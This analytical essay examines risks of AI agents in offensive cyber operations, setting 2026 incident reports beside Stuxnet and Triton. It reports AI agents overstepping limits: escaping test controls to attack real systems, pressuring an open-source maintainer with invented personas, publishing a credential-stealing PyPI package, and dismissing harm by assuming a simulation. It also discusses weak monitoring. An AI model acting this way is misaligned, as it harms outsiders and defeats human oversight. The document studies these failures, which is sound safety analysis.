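The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident of its own two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet against real people and organizations, 19 in all by the institute's count.

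Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The gap may overstate the difference between the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long effort by one agent.

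In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who looks after the code, to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's investigation has found no resulting harm, but the institute admits that in several cases an alert person, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, after the behavior had gone on for up to three days.

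Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents did not have to break out of anything, since the institute had given them open internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. The agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute explains that it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

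Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds. The institute does not think this explains everything, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed. Under the formula above, they would do that only if the forbidden route looked easier than the allowed one, or if training had already made such routes a habit.

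The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, so the tests put no outsiders at risk. The three sets of results cannot be combined into one rate, but comparing them shows how much the setting varied.

| Test | Access to the internet | Limits the agents had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July | Blocked, until agents got past the controls | Use only the named flaw | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
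| UK institute, live incident, July | Open | Nothing explicit about conduct online | 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| UK institute, GPT-6 Astra, reported in September | Simulated | In some runs, only what was on a list | Unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%) |

The hacking filters were off in all three tests. The third is the most worrying test of whether models stay within limits, because some of the attacks came after the instructions had excluded them. It is also the easiest to discount, because a model that recognizes a simulation may take risks it would avoid on a real network. Even for the live incident, the institute has mixed evidence on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

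Anthropic reported similar incidents that summer, and The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that every frontier model the institute had tested for cheating cheated. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face incident, because the victim found and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

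### Would military orders be tighter?

All this evidence comes from tests that deliberately removed safeguards. A military cyber team would not normally give an agent an impossible puzzle and leave it alone for days. The team's orders would name a target, and an officer would probably approve each stage. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and has no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing.

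OpenAI has the strongest evidence for this objection. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym, first with the bare instructions it uses for research models and then with the setup its customers get. That setup consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that, among other things, encourage the model to stay within bounds) and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). With the customer setup, the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also tried a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it examined.

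A rough calculation shows how much such a reduction could matter. If OpenAI had run 20,000 agents, which is a guess because it says only that there were tens of thousands, the 700 attackers would be 3.5 percent of them. If a cyber team ran 20 agents, each with that same risk independent of the others, there would be about a 51 percent chance that at least one exceeded its instructions. With a risk 100 times lower, the chance would be about 0.7 percent, so a state that wrote good standing instructions would be far safer than one that did not.

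These are preliminary results from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall this far, not that it typically does, and it changed the prompt and the harness together, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped. Even if the figure is right, a cyber team could not simply copy the setup. OpenAI's customers mostly do not want the model to break into anything, so a rule against compromising other people's systems barely restricts them. A cyber team needs the model to break into one system and leave the rest alone. The team would have to switch off the filters for the same reason OpenAI and the British institute did. A reviewing model that flagged every intrusion would also flag the ones the team had ordered, and officers who had to approve dozens of these a day would soon approve them without much thought.

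Offensive work also rewards persistence. A well-defended ministry may have no opening that an agent can find, and the officers who order the attack cannot know this beforehand. For the agent, this resembles an impossible task. The team will probably judge agents by whether they get in. If it trains the model further on successful operations, it will reward whatever methods produced them, as OpenAI did by accident.

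Tighter orders would do most good if the team enforced them outside the model, for example through network controls that let the agent reach only the ministry's addresses. AISI similarly concluded that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect it. But attackers often go through other people's computers to reach their target, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face, so a short list of permitted addresses would make the agent safer but might also make the operation fail. The test results from OpenAI and AISI therefore probably overstate the danger for a team that restricts its agent this way despite that risk, but are a fair warning to a team that does not.

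### The stolen model in the cyber team

Suppose the thief's cyber agent, which has orders to copy documents from one foreign ministry, ran on OpenAI's persistent research model. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down that family of models and locked away the weights, and two days later it stopped all work on the model behind the attack. The thief's copy would have kept running. The thief's team might learn what was wrong with it from OpenAI's report, if they realized the report described their model.

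A stolen copy would keep the habits that OpenAI traced to training, because they are in the weights. It would lack the customer setup that reduced those habits, unless the thief had stolen that too, though the team could write its own standing instructions. If the team trained away the model's refusals, the model might also lose the occasional hesitation that led one of OpenAI's agents to stay out of the attack and another to spare Hugging Face's machines.

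Other parts of the case would carry over less easily. The team has no automatic grader for the agents to fool, and it would probably run a few dozen agents rather than tens of thousands, so there would be fewer chances for one to find a dangerous route and share it. The team also has a reason to watch its agents closely, since a clumsy one could expose the operation.

Suppose the agent finds no way into the ministry on the first day. On the second day it discovers that a software supplier has access to the ministry's network, so it breaks into the supplier instead. Its instructions don't forbid this. The supplier also serves a hospital in a friendly country, and the agent searches the hospital's systems for usable passwords. The team receives the documents on the third day and reports a success.

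To find out what else the agent had touched, the team would have to read its records. METR's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not read them without help from GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The team would probably use the stolen model to check itself, with much the same blind spots. OpenAI could also compare its findings with Hugging Face's, which is how it learned on 20 July whose servers its agents had been in, but the thief's team could not check with the hospital.

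## Stuxnet and an AI-written package: code beyond its target

Hugging Face ended the July 2026 attack by shutting OpenAI's agents out of its servers. Stopping an attack this way is harder once the attacker has released code that copies itself or that strangers install, because the code keeps running on the systems it has reached. Collateral spread occurs when malicious code reaches systems other than its intended target. The costliest known example is NotPetya, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia's military after it spread from Ukraine in 2017. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, did far less damage outside its target, but researchers have studied its path in unusual detail. In 2026 an Anthropic model caused a much smaller case, in which no person had chosen how the code would spread.

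### How Stuxnet traveled

Stuxnet targeted Natanz, a plant where Iran enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the centrifuges. The controllers had no internet connection, so engineers programmed them from Windows computers and often carried files on USB sticks. The attackers had to get their code onto one of those Windows computers.

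According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, an early version of Stuxnet could infect a computer only when someone opened a doctored file in the controllers' engineering software. In 2009 the attackers switched to a version that copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, and could infect ordinary Windows computers. Langner suspects that they had lost direct access to the people who worked on the machines. The new version reached more computers, but was easier to find because it exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen certificates to pass as legitimate software.

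About once a month, Stuxnet ran the centrifuges a third too fast for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a stop. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010.

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* has the best infection counts. Symantec, an American security company, monitored the traffic infected computers sent to the attackers' servers. By 29 September 2010 it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent were in Iran, leaving roughly 40,000 elsewhere. The true total was higher, since many infected computers could not reach the servers, and Iran seems to have blocked the connections from late August.

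### Did it escape from Natanz?

The best-known account is *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with unnamed officials. They said a programming error let the worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) infect an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and went online, the worm started spreading around the world. American officials suspected that Israel had changed the code. One told President Obama, "we don't know if we were part of that activity." Obama asked whether to stop the attacks, then ordered them to continue.

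The worm's own logs are evidence against this account. Every copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through. The 3,280 copies that Symantec collected recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which began with ten initial infections at five organizations with a presence in Iran. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded from the logs that every infection had started outside Natanz. The attackers had infected companies connected to the nuclear program, and the worm was spreading from these companies on its way to the plant.

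Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of the software for programming Siemens controllers, also raised technical objections. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes him pointing out that the worm could spread only through local networks and removable media. He also thought that a controller could not have infected the engineer's laptop, because the controller held only the part of the code that attacked the motors. A reader replied that the laptop could have caught the worm from another computer at the plant. Constantine answered that engineers isolate a computer while it is connected to a controller. He admitted that he might have some details wrong. One error was dating the last version to March 2010, since Symantec found one from April. His claim that the worm was never widespread is also hard to reconcile with Symantec's count.

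The logs are better evidence than the officials' story. They cover only about an eighth of the infections Symantec counted, so a separate leak from Natanz remains possible. But the officials gave Obama their explanation within days, months before Symantec published its analysis, and may have guessed wrong. Sanger told Michigan Public in a 2012 radio interview that he and his colleagues had at first thought that officials released the worm outside the plant to get it in, but that "we had it backward." Given the logs, their first idea now looks closer to the truth.

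If a bug had let the worm out, better testing might have caught it. According to Sanger, the Americans tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had given up, but those tests could show only what it would do to a centrifuge. How far it spread depended on whose networks it entered. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, identifies one of the first victims as Behpajooh, an Iranian automation firm that the attackers infected three times. Two of those infections hardly spread. After the other, in March 2010, the worm reached Iran's largest steel maker, which did business with dozens of other companies, and by July it was in Russia and Belarus. According to Symantec, the version behind that infection accounted for 69 percent of the recorded cases, although the April version was almost identical.

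Kaspersky attributes Stuxnet's spread beyond its target to "certain errors or design flaws." Symantec thinks the attackers may have accepted the extra infections to reach computers with no internet connection. Eric Byres, an engineer who spent months analyzing the worm, told KALW (2012) that each change the makers made to improve their chances also increased the risk that it would break out. His account fits Symantec's explanation better, though both companies may be partly right.

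### The limits in the code

Stuxnet's makers tried to limit its spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, and it copied itself from an infected computer to USB sticks for only 21 days. It would not install itself on any computer after 24 June 2012, or on a computer whose Windows settings contained a particular value, which Symantec thinks may have been a "do not infect" marker.

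These limits applied to each stick and each computer, so they did not cap the total number of infections. Suppose each infected computer infects two sticks, and each stick infects three more computers, which is the limit. Each round is then six times as large as the one before, and after five rounds a single infection has grown to more than 9,000. If only one infected computer in four infects a stick, and that stick still infects three computers, each computer causes 0.75 new infections on average, and the chain dies out after about four computers. The spread therefore depended on how many sticks people used, which the makers could not control.

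The limits on the payload, the part of the code that did the damage, worked much better. The payload checked for one model of controller running at least 33 motor-speed drives from either of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running in the expected range. On any other equipment it did nothing. Neither Symantec nor Kaspersky describes damaged machinery at another plant.

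Still, the infections outside Natanz did some harm. People had to clean the computers, and the attackers could have run further programs on any that were able to reach their servers. Symantec saw no sign that they did, but the owners depended on the attackers' restraint.

### The package that Mythos 5 published

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, the company's models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests with it, had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the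 safeguards that customers get.

In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The remaining run, by Mythos 5, involved PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install Python packages. Mythos 5 found a document telling employees of a fictional company to install a package that did not exist. It decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It failed to get a phone number, then found a provider that did not require one.

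The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages automatically to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defenses then removed the package.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. When scanners began installing its package, it assumed they were part of the exercise and did not reconsider.

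These details come from Anthropic. The news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) also relies on the company for them. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which turned up in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing similar or worse.

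### Comparing the two

| | Stuxnet | Mythos 5's package |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the route | Its makers, who changed it from version to version | The model, during a single run |
| What limited the damage | A payload that ignored almost all equipment | Removal from the registry after about an hour |
| How the spread came to light | An antivirus company found it almost a year after the first known infection | PyPI's automatic defenses flagged the package, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own later search |
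| Who could stop it | The makers, until others blocked their servers, and then only the owners of infected computers | PyPI could stop new installations, and Anthropic could have stopped the model |

Unintended damage depends roughly on the number of outside systems the code reaches multiplied by the share of them it harms. Stuxnet infected more than 6,000 times as many computers as Mythos 5's package, which reached 15 outside systems. But Stuxnet's payload harmed almost none of the outside computers it reached, while Anthropic says the package affected any system that ran it. Stuxnet's payload may therefore have harmed fewer outsiders than the package did.

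The package could have affected many more systems. It reached only 15 because it did not copy itself and because PyPI reacted quickly, and neither was a precaution taken by the model. That count is also a poor guide to the effect of a longer release, since automatic scanners install new packages soon after they appear, while ordinary users might have installed it later.

Stuxnet contained a routine for uninstalling itself, and an infected computer with an internet connection would run whatever code the attackers' servers sent. The attackers could probably have removed the worm from many computers, although doing so would have drawn attention to the operation. They lost that option when others redirected the servers' addresses to cut the attackers off. After that, owners had to clean their own machines and install Microsoft's patches.

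Anthropic could have stopped the model that wrote the package, but it did not know there was a problem. It concedes that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. PyPI could remove the package but could not undo the theft of the security company's credentials. The two victims Anthropic had reached when it published its account had not noticed the intrusions.

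### Would an agent build in the same limits?

A state can contain its malware by writing code that doesn't copy itself, making it act only on equipment that matches the target, giving it an expiry date, keeping a channel for calling it back, and testing it on a replica. Stuxnet's makers used all five methods at some point, but in 2009 they let the code copy itself, apparently because the early version's reach was too limited. They probably took such care because they needed secrecy and their governments feared the consequences of a mistake. Sanger reports that Obama worried about damage outside Natanz and about giving other countries an excuse for their own attacks.

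A human team would already know these reasons. An agent with a vague goal might know them too and still ignore them, as many of OpenAI's agents ignored the limits of their test. Mythos 5 had instructions to find a hidden piece of data, with no limits on where to look. It evidently did not make its package check whose computer it was on, although it knew the fictional company's name and could easily have written such a check.

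This is weak evidence about how Mythos 5 would act in a real operation, because it had concluded that there were no outsiders to protect. The other two models provide better evidence. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that its target was real but carried on, in two of them because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they can't show that newer models are more careful.

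An agent may also lack the information to write a check as narrow as Stuxnet's. Stuxnet's makers could do so because they had first sent in a program that mapped the plant's controllers, which took months. An agent ordered to get into a ministry knows little about the ministry's computers on its first day, so it might write code that runs on every machine it reaches and reports back, then pick out the useful machines. This approach does the most unintended damage at the start of the operation, when the agent knows least.

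A person would not always do better. Stuxnet's makers had months of preparation, a replica of the target and a president who approved each step, and their worm still reached 155 countries. A model that can write a malicious package can also add a check on where the package runs, and probably would if instructed to. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. The people giving the orders therefore have to specify the limits themselves, because they can't count on the agent to supply them.

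### The stolen model in the cyber team

Suppose the thief's agent learns that a software supplier to the foreign ministry uses a package from a public registry, and the agent publishes a malicious version of that package. The supplier installs it, but so do programmers in the thief's own country and in an ally's armed forces.

Stuxnet's makers had a mild version of this problem. In November 2012 Chevron became the first American company to admit that the worm had spread on its machines, according to Kushner in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*. The worm's payload would have ignored any equipment that did not match Natanz's. But a package that steals credentials from every computer it runs on would also steal from the thief's friends if they ran it.

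The agent might then use credentials from its own side without recognizing them, as Mythos 5 used those of a security company it had never heard of. This would look like a foreign attack to the state's own defenders. The cyber team could tell them the truth, but then more people would know about the operation, and perhaps about the stolen model.

The agent would not normally hold the false belief behind the Mythos 5 case, since the team would tell it that its target was real. But if the model kept refusing to attack, the team might tell it that the operation was an exercise. That would get around some refusals but also give the agent the same reason Mythos 5 had for ignoring the danger to outsiders.

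An officer could review every release, which is more practical than approving every break-in because an agent rarely needs to publish code. The officer could also require the code to check that it is on the ministry's network before doing anything.

The state could also use a "do not infect" marker, as Stuxnet may have done, and set it on its own government's computers. To protect an ally, the state would have to tell the ally about the marker, and if the ministry found out, the ministry could set it too.

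## The Triton attack of 2017: unplanned physical effects

In 2017, malicious code called Triton reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers had months of access but still shut the plant down twice, apparently by mistake. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, kept its damage mostly inside one plant because they had mapped that plant before attacking. Nothing suggests that the Triton attackers used AI, but a state could use a stolen model to attack a similar plant or to help run one of its own. In both cases, the state would be changing equipment that controls heat and pressure.

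### How a plant divides control from safety

A refinery heats and pressurizes flammable materials around the clock. Its control system keeps the process steady by reading sensors and adjusting valves, pumps and burners, and it displays the results to operators. A safety system with separate controllers checks for dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shuts equipment down if it detects one. E&E News, an American energy news service, compares the safety system to a household circuit breaker, which trips automatically.

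Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) analyzes Triton, which the industrial-security company calls TRISIS, and describes how engineers make safety systems reliable. Each controller in the Triconex line, the kind at the Saudi plant, has three processors that run the same program and compare their results. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller stops using that processor. Engineers also design safety controllers to stop the process when the controllers themselves fail. They accept the financial cost of unnecessary shutdowns because a missed one can kill people.

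The three processors protect against random faults, such as an error in one processor's memory. They offer less protection against an intruder who changes the program on all three, because the processors would then agree on the wrong answer. Plants therefore also rely on keeping intruders away from the safety system, but some connect it to the same network as the control system, which saves wiring and lets operators see safety readings on their usual screens. Anyone who breaks into the control system can then reach the safety system. Triconex controllers also have a physical key switch that, in its "run" position, prevents anyone from changing the program over the network.

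### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The plant, Petro Rabigh, covers 3,000 acres on the Red Sea coast. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the attackers were in the company's office network by May 2017. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, thought they had been there since 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). A badly configured firewall let them move from the office network to the computers that engineers used to run the plant.

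In June a safety controller tripped and stopped part of the plant, although everything seemed to be working normally. Idaho National Laboratory dates this to Friday 2 June, while E&E News and Dark Reading put it on a Saturday. The plant restarted about a week later, with the attackers still in its systems.

The people involved disagree about why nobody noticed the attackers. Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the later investigation, said that Schneider Electric, the French manufacturer of the controllers, had blamed a mechanical failure and that its inquiry was "insufficient". Schneider replied that it had not been at the plant, and that the plant's staff had removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory in California. It said the processors had lost their memory when they lost power, so the laboratory could test only the hardware, which worked. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider's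 specialists ran tests on-site. Schneider and the plant's operator both had reasons to blame someone else, but if Schneider is right about the processors, the plant's staff destroyed the best evidence before anyone suspected an attack.

The attackers ran their programs several more times in June and July. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers shut down the refinery's equipment. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or the plant floor. This time they searched more widely and found strange traffic between the office network and the engineers' computers. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company that owned 37.5 percent of it, which found the files that became known as Triton. Gutmanis, whom E&E News' sources describe as the team's leader, recalled a "state of panic" in which nobody could rule out that an employee was responsible.

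The plant reported the outage resolved on 14 August. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which is hard to reconcile with its description of a complete ten-day shutdown. E&E News reports that the company sold more than $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day, so ten days without sales would have cost it roughly $250 million. Probably only part of the complex stopped, as E&E News describes, or the plant sold stored products.

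### The mistake that exposed the attackers

Triton was the first known cyberattack on a safety system, according to Schneider Electric's *One Year After Triton* (2018). Andrew Kling, the company's director of cybersecurity, told Control Global (*First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*) that the attackers had developed their code over several weeks and that on 4 August the controllers detected a mistake in it. The controllers' processors check that they are all running the same program. That check failed, so the controllers brought the plant to a safe state.

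FireEye, the American security company that Petro Rabigh hired, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. It argued that they could have stopped the plant with a simple command, but kept trying to install working code instead. *TRISIS Takeaways*, by the Dragos analyst Jimmy Wylie, makes a similar argument, describing Triton as a tool for keeping access to the safety system, probably for use with an attack on the control system. The shutdown also worked against the attackers, since it led to their discovery.

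In March 2022, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of Russia's defense ministry. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, Gladkikh and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while it appeared to operate normally, but a fault in the code caused two emergency shutdowns. In 2018 they allegedly researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. Prosecutors would have to prove these allegations in court, but FireEye, Schneider and Wylie had reached compatible conclusions from the technical evidence, so the claim that the shutdowns were unintended is fairly secure.

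Breaking into a refinery's safety system was misuse, whatever the attackers planned to do with it, but the shutdowns were an accident.

The plant's staff had also made the mistake of leaving the controllers' key switch in the "program" position, which allowed the attackers to change the code. Dragos thought the "run" position would have made this much harder. In Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats*, Gary Williams of Schneider said the intruder "was logged on and playing with code".

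### Why physical effects are hard to predict

Dragos' *The Complex World of Offensive ICS Operations* explains that getting into a plant's computers and causing a particular physical effect are separate tasks. The same program on the same model of controller can have different effects at two refineries, because engineers set up each safety system after studying that plant's hazards.

An intruder may need a plant's own figures to predict even whether a simple tank will overflow. Suppose a tank has 50 cubic meters of free space, and liquid flows in at 100 cubic meters an hour and out at 95. The tank overflows after 10 hours. If the outflow is really 99 cubic meters an hour, the tank overflows after 50 hours, and at 101 it never does. An intruder whose estimate of the outflow was off by about 6 percent could therefore be wrong about whether the tank would overflow at all. The plant's engineers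 would know the real figures from its design documents and years of measurements.

Reactors can be harder to predict than tanks. Some chemical reactions give off heat and also run faster as they get hotter. A reactor running such a reaction may tolerate a small drop in cooling but overheat after a slightly larger one.

An attacker can buy a controller and test code on it. This may reveal software errors, although the Triton attackers missed at least one, but it won't show how the refinery connected to the controller would respond. Stuxnet's makers had a replica of the centrifuges, but a refinery is hard to copy.

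Dragos therefore thought that an attacker was far more likely to shut a plant down than to damage it. Almost any noticeable change to a safety system can stop production, because operators no longer trust the system and have to investigate. To destroy equipment, an attacker would have to find a point in the process where nothing else would prevent the damage. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn enough to find one by spying on computer networks alone.

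### If the safety system had failed silently

If the code had worked, nothing visible would have happened at first. The plant would have kept running without its last automatic protection. How much danger this adds can be estimated with a formula that safety engineers use in more elaborate forms:

accidents per year = d × s × o.

Here d is the number of dangerous conditions per year, s is the share of them that the safety system misses, and o is the share that other protections miss, such as pressure-relief valves and alert operators. Suppose a dangerous condition arises once every 10 years, the safety system misses one in 1,000, and the other protections miss one in 10. An accident would then happen about once every 100,000 years on average. If someone disables the safety system, s becomes 1, and an accident would happen about once every 100 years.

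These invented numbers illustrate how a disabled safety system may go unnoticed for a long time. Over two months, the chance of an accident would be only about 0.17 percent. An accident would happen when an ordinary fault occurred, perhaps long after the attackers had lost interest. If they also controlled the rest of the plant, they could create a dangerous condition themselves, and the outcome would depend only on the remaining protections. E&E News reports that investigators thought the attackers could have taken over the rest of the plant.

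According to Gutmanis, the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide or an explosion. E&E News compares it with the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Fortune (2022) reports that American officials gave a similar warning because the refinery's work involved sulfur. But Dragos wrote that the other layers of protection should limit the damage in most cases. The two assessments can both be true, since the worst case would also require those layers to fail.

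The attackers' own government might not have wanted such an accident. If Russia was responsible, as the indictment alleges, it attacked Saudi Arabia while relations between the two countries were improving. King Salman met President Putin in Moscow in the autumn of 2017, and E&E News quotes a Moscow analyst who doubted that anyone senior in the Kremlin would have ordered such an attack. Some observers thought the hackers were using the plant for practice. An explosion caused by code installed for practice or for a future war would have been a disaster for Russia too.

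### What AI agents could do against a plant

The hacking incidents of 2026 are evidence about how attackers gain access more than about physical effects. Agents as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face could probably do some of the work that took Triton's attackers weeks. The comparison is loose, because Hugging Face is an internet company, while a refinery's equipment is older and sits behind several networks.

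The closest evidence on physical effects comes from Anthropic's drone simulation, in which even the best model missed a moving vehicle more often than not, although it could correct its code after each launch. An agent that had broken into a refinery would be working on live equipment from the start, and a failed attempt could shut the plant down. The models in the simulation also got a fairly clear result after every launch, whereas an agent that disabled a safety controller might get no result until a dangerous condition arose.

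An agent could also mistake a real refinery for a training simulator, as Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a staged exercise. The refinery's control screen might look to the agent much like a simulator's. Plant operators train on simulators, and text about these simulators is public, so the agent would have some basis for this mistake.

An AI agent could cause repeated shutdowns by persisting after the first. The Triton attackers continued after the June shutdown, probably because nobody had caught them. An agent ordered to get its code working might likewise treat a shutdown that did not expose the attack as a failed attempt to learn from. Nobody would have told it that trying again could stop the plant again.

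### A state's own plants and the 2025 guidance

A state that used a model in its own refineries or power stations would have the engineering data that intruders lack, but it would still have to decide how far to trust the model. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries issued advice on this in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computer equipment that controls physical processes.

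According to the agencies, small models that predict, for example, when a pump will fail can run close to the equipment, while language models typically run in a company's offices, on data that the plant has exported. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They point out that a language model can make up a plausible answer, and that it may answer the same question differently each time because its developers usually build in some randomness. It may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing.

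They also warn about drift, the form of distribution shift that occurs when a plant changes after the model's training. Suppose a refinery trains a model on years of data from processing light crude oil and then switches to a heavier grade. Temperatures that used to mean trouble may now be normal, so the model could raise false alarms or miss real problems. False alarms tire operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. If the model works well, operators may lose the skills they need when it fails.

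CISA and its partners recommend testing a model on separate equipment first, then under more realistic conditions, and only then in the working plant. They want a person involved whenever a model acts on the process, and a way to return to conventional or manual control if it performs badly. They concede that a model that directly controls equipment can cause a problem that escalates before the operators notice, a difficulty the Patriot crews also had.

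The agencies also suggest that staff check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. This is a better check than a second copy of the model, because a thermometer does not have the model's blind spots. The check works less well if the model gets its data from the same faulty thermometer.

The advice contains no maximum error rate and no record of accidents. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computers, and they leave open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. Still, the basic rule of keeping the safety system separate from the model is easy to apply. If a plant follows it, a bad recommendation may cause a shutdown, but the safety system can still prevent an explosion. If the model can change both the control system and the safety system, a single error could defeat both.

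Training a model on plant data also creates a new target. The agencies warn that plant diagrams and operating records are highly valuable to attackers, and that a model may retain some of its training data. A state that trained a model on its refineries would thus collect in one place much of the knowledge the Triton attackers would have needed.

### Would a more capable model cause fewer accidents?

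A more capable model would probably have made fewer mistakes than the people who wrote Triton. In Anthropic's drone test, Opus 5 did much better than Kimi K3. A strong model might have found the fault that tripped the controllers, or tested the code more thoroughly on a spare controller.

The opposite argument is that a state would attempt more attacks. Operations like Triton have been rare partly because they are difficult and expensive. Kling thought the attackers had "unlimited resources", and FireEye told its customers that entire teams at the Russian institute may have been involved. If a model did most of that work, a state could attack many plants at once, including some it would otherwise not have thought worth the effort.

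A hypothetical calculation combines both effects. Suppose an attack without AI has a 40 percent chance of causing an accident through a software error and an independent 20 percent chance of causing one because the attackers misunderstand the physical process. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52 percent. Suppose a capable AI model cuts the software risk to 4 percent but cannot reduce the other risk because it lacks the plant's data. The chance of an accident falls to 1 − 0.96 × 0.8, or about 23 percent. A tenfold reduction in software risk therefore cuts the accident risk per attack by only a little more than half. If the state then attacks about 2.2 times as many plants, it causes as many accidents as it would have without AI.

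The kind of accident would also change. Software errors, like the one in Triton, tend to trip the safety system and stop the plant, whereas a misunderstanding of the process can leave the plant running in a dangerous condition. In the example, the expected number of these more dangerous mistakes rises from 0.20 to 0.46 for every attack the state used to make. Better code would also remove a warning, since the faulty code alerted Petro Rabigh.

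A capable model might understand the process too. It can read thousands of pages of engineering documents, and it might find the plant's hazard studies if they are stored on the plant's network. Dragos doubted in 2017 that network spying would yield enough information, but language models could not yet read such material quickly. A better model might also recognize that it knew too little and stop. But the evidence for such caution is mixed, because GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds more often than an earlier model in the British institute's simulations.

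A better model would probably reduce the risk of an accident in a single operation that people would have carried out anyway. If a state used the model to attack many more plants, the risk would more likely rise, and more of the accidents would be serious. Nobody has the data to say how many more attacks a state would make, which is as much a political choice as a technical one. A government that feared retaliation might make no more than before.

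### The stolen model in a refinery

Suppose the thief's government fears a war and orders its cyber team to get into a rival's refinery and wait. The agent reaches the safety controllers and needs to check whether its code works. The surest test is to install the code on one of them, which could stop the refinery in peacetime and reveal the operation. People made roughly this mistake in 2017, so the risk exists even without a stolen model. But the team has probably trained away the model's refusals, along with any reluctance to tamper with safety equipment. The team could let the agent read from the plant's systems and require an officer's approval for any change. That would be a sensible limit, but the officer would rely mainly on the agent's own record, in which its actions look harmless.

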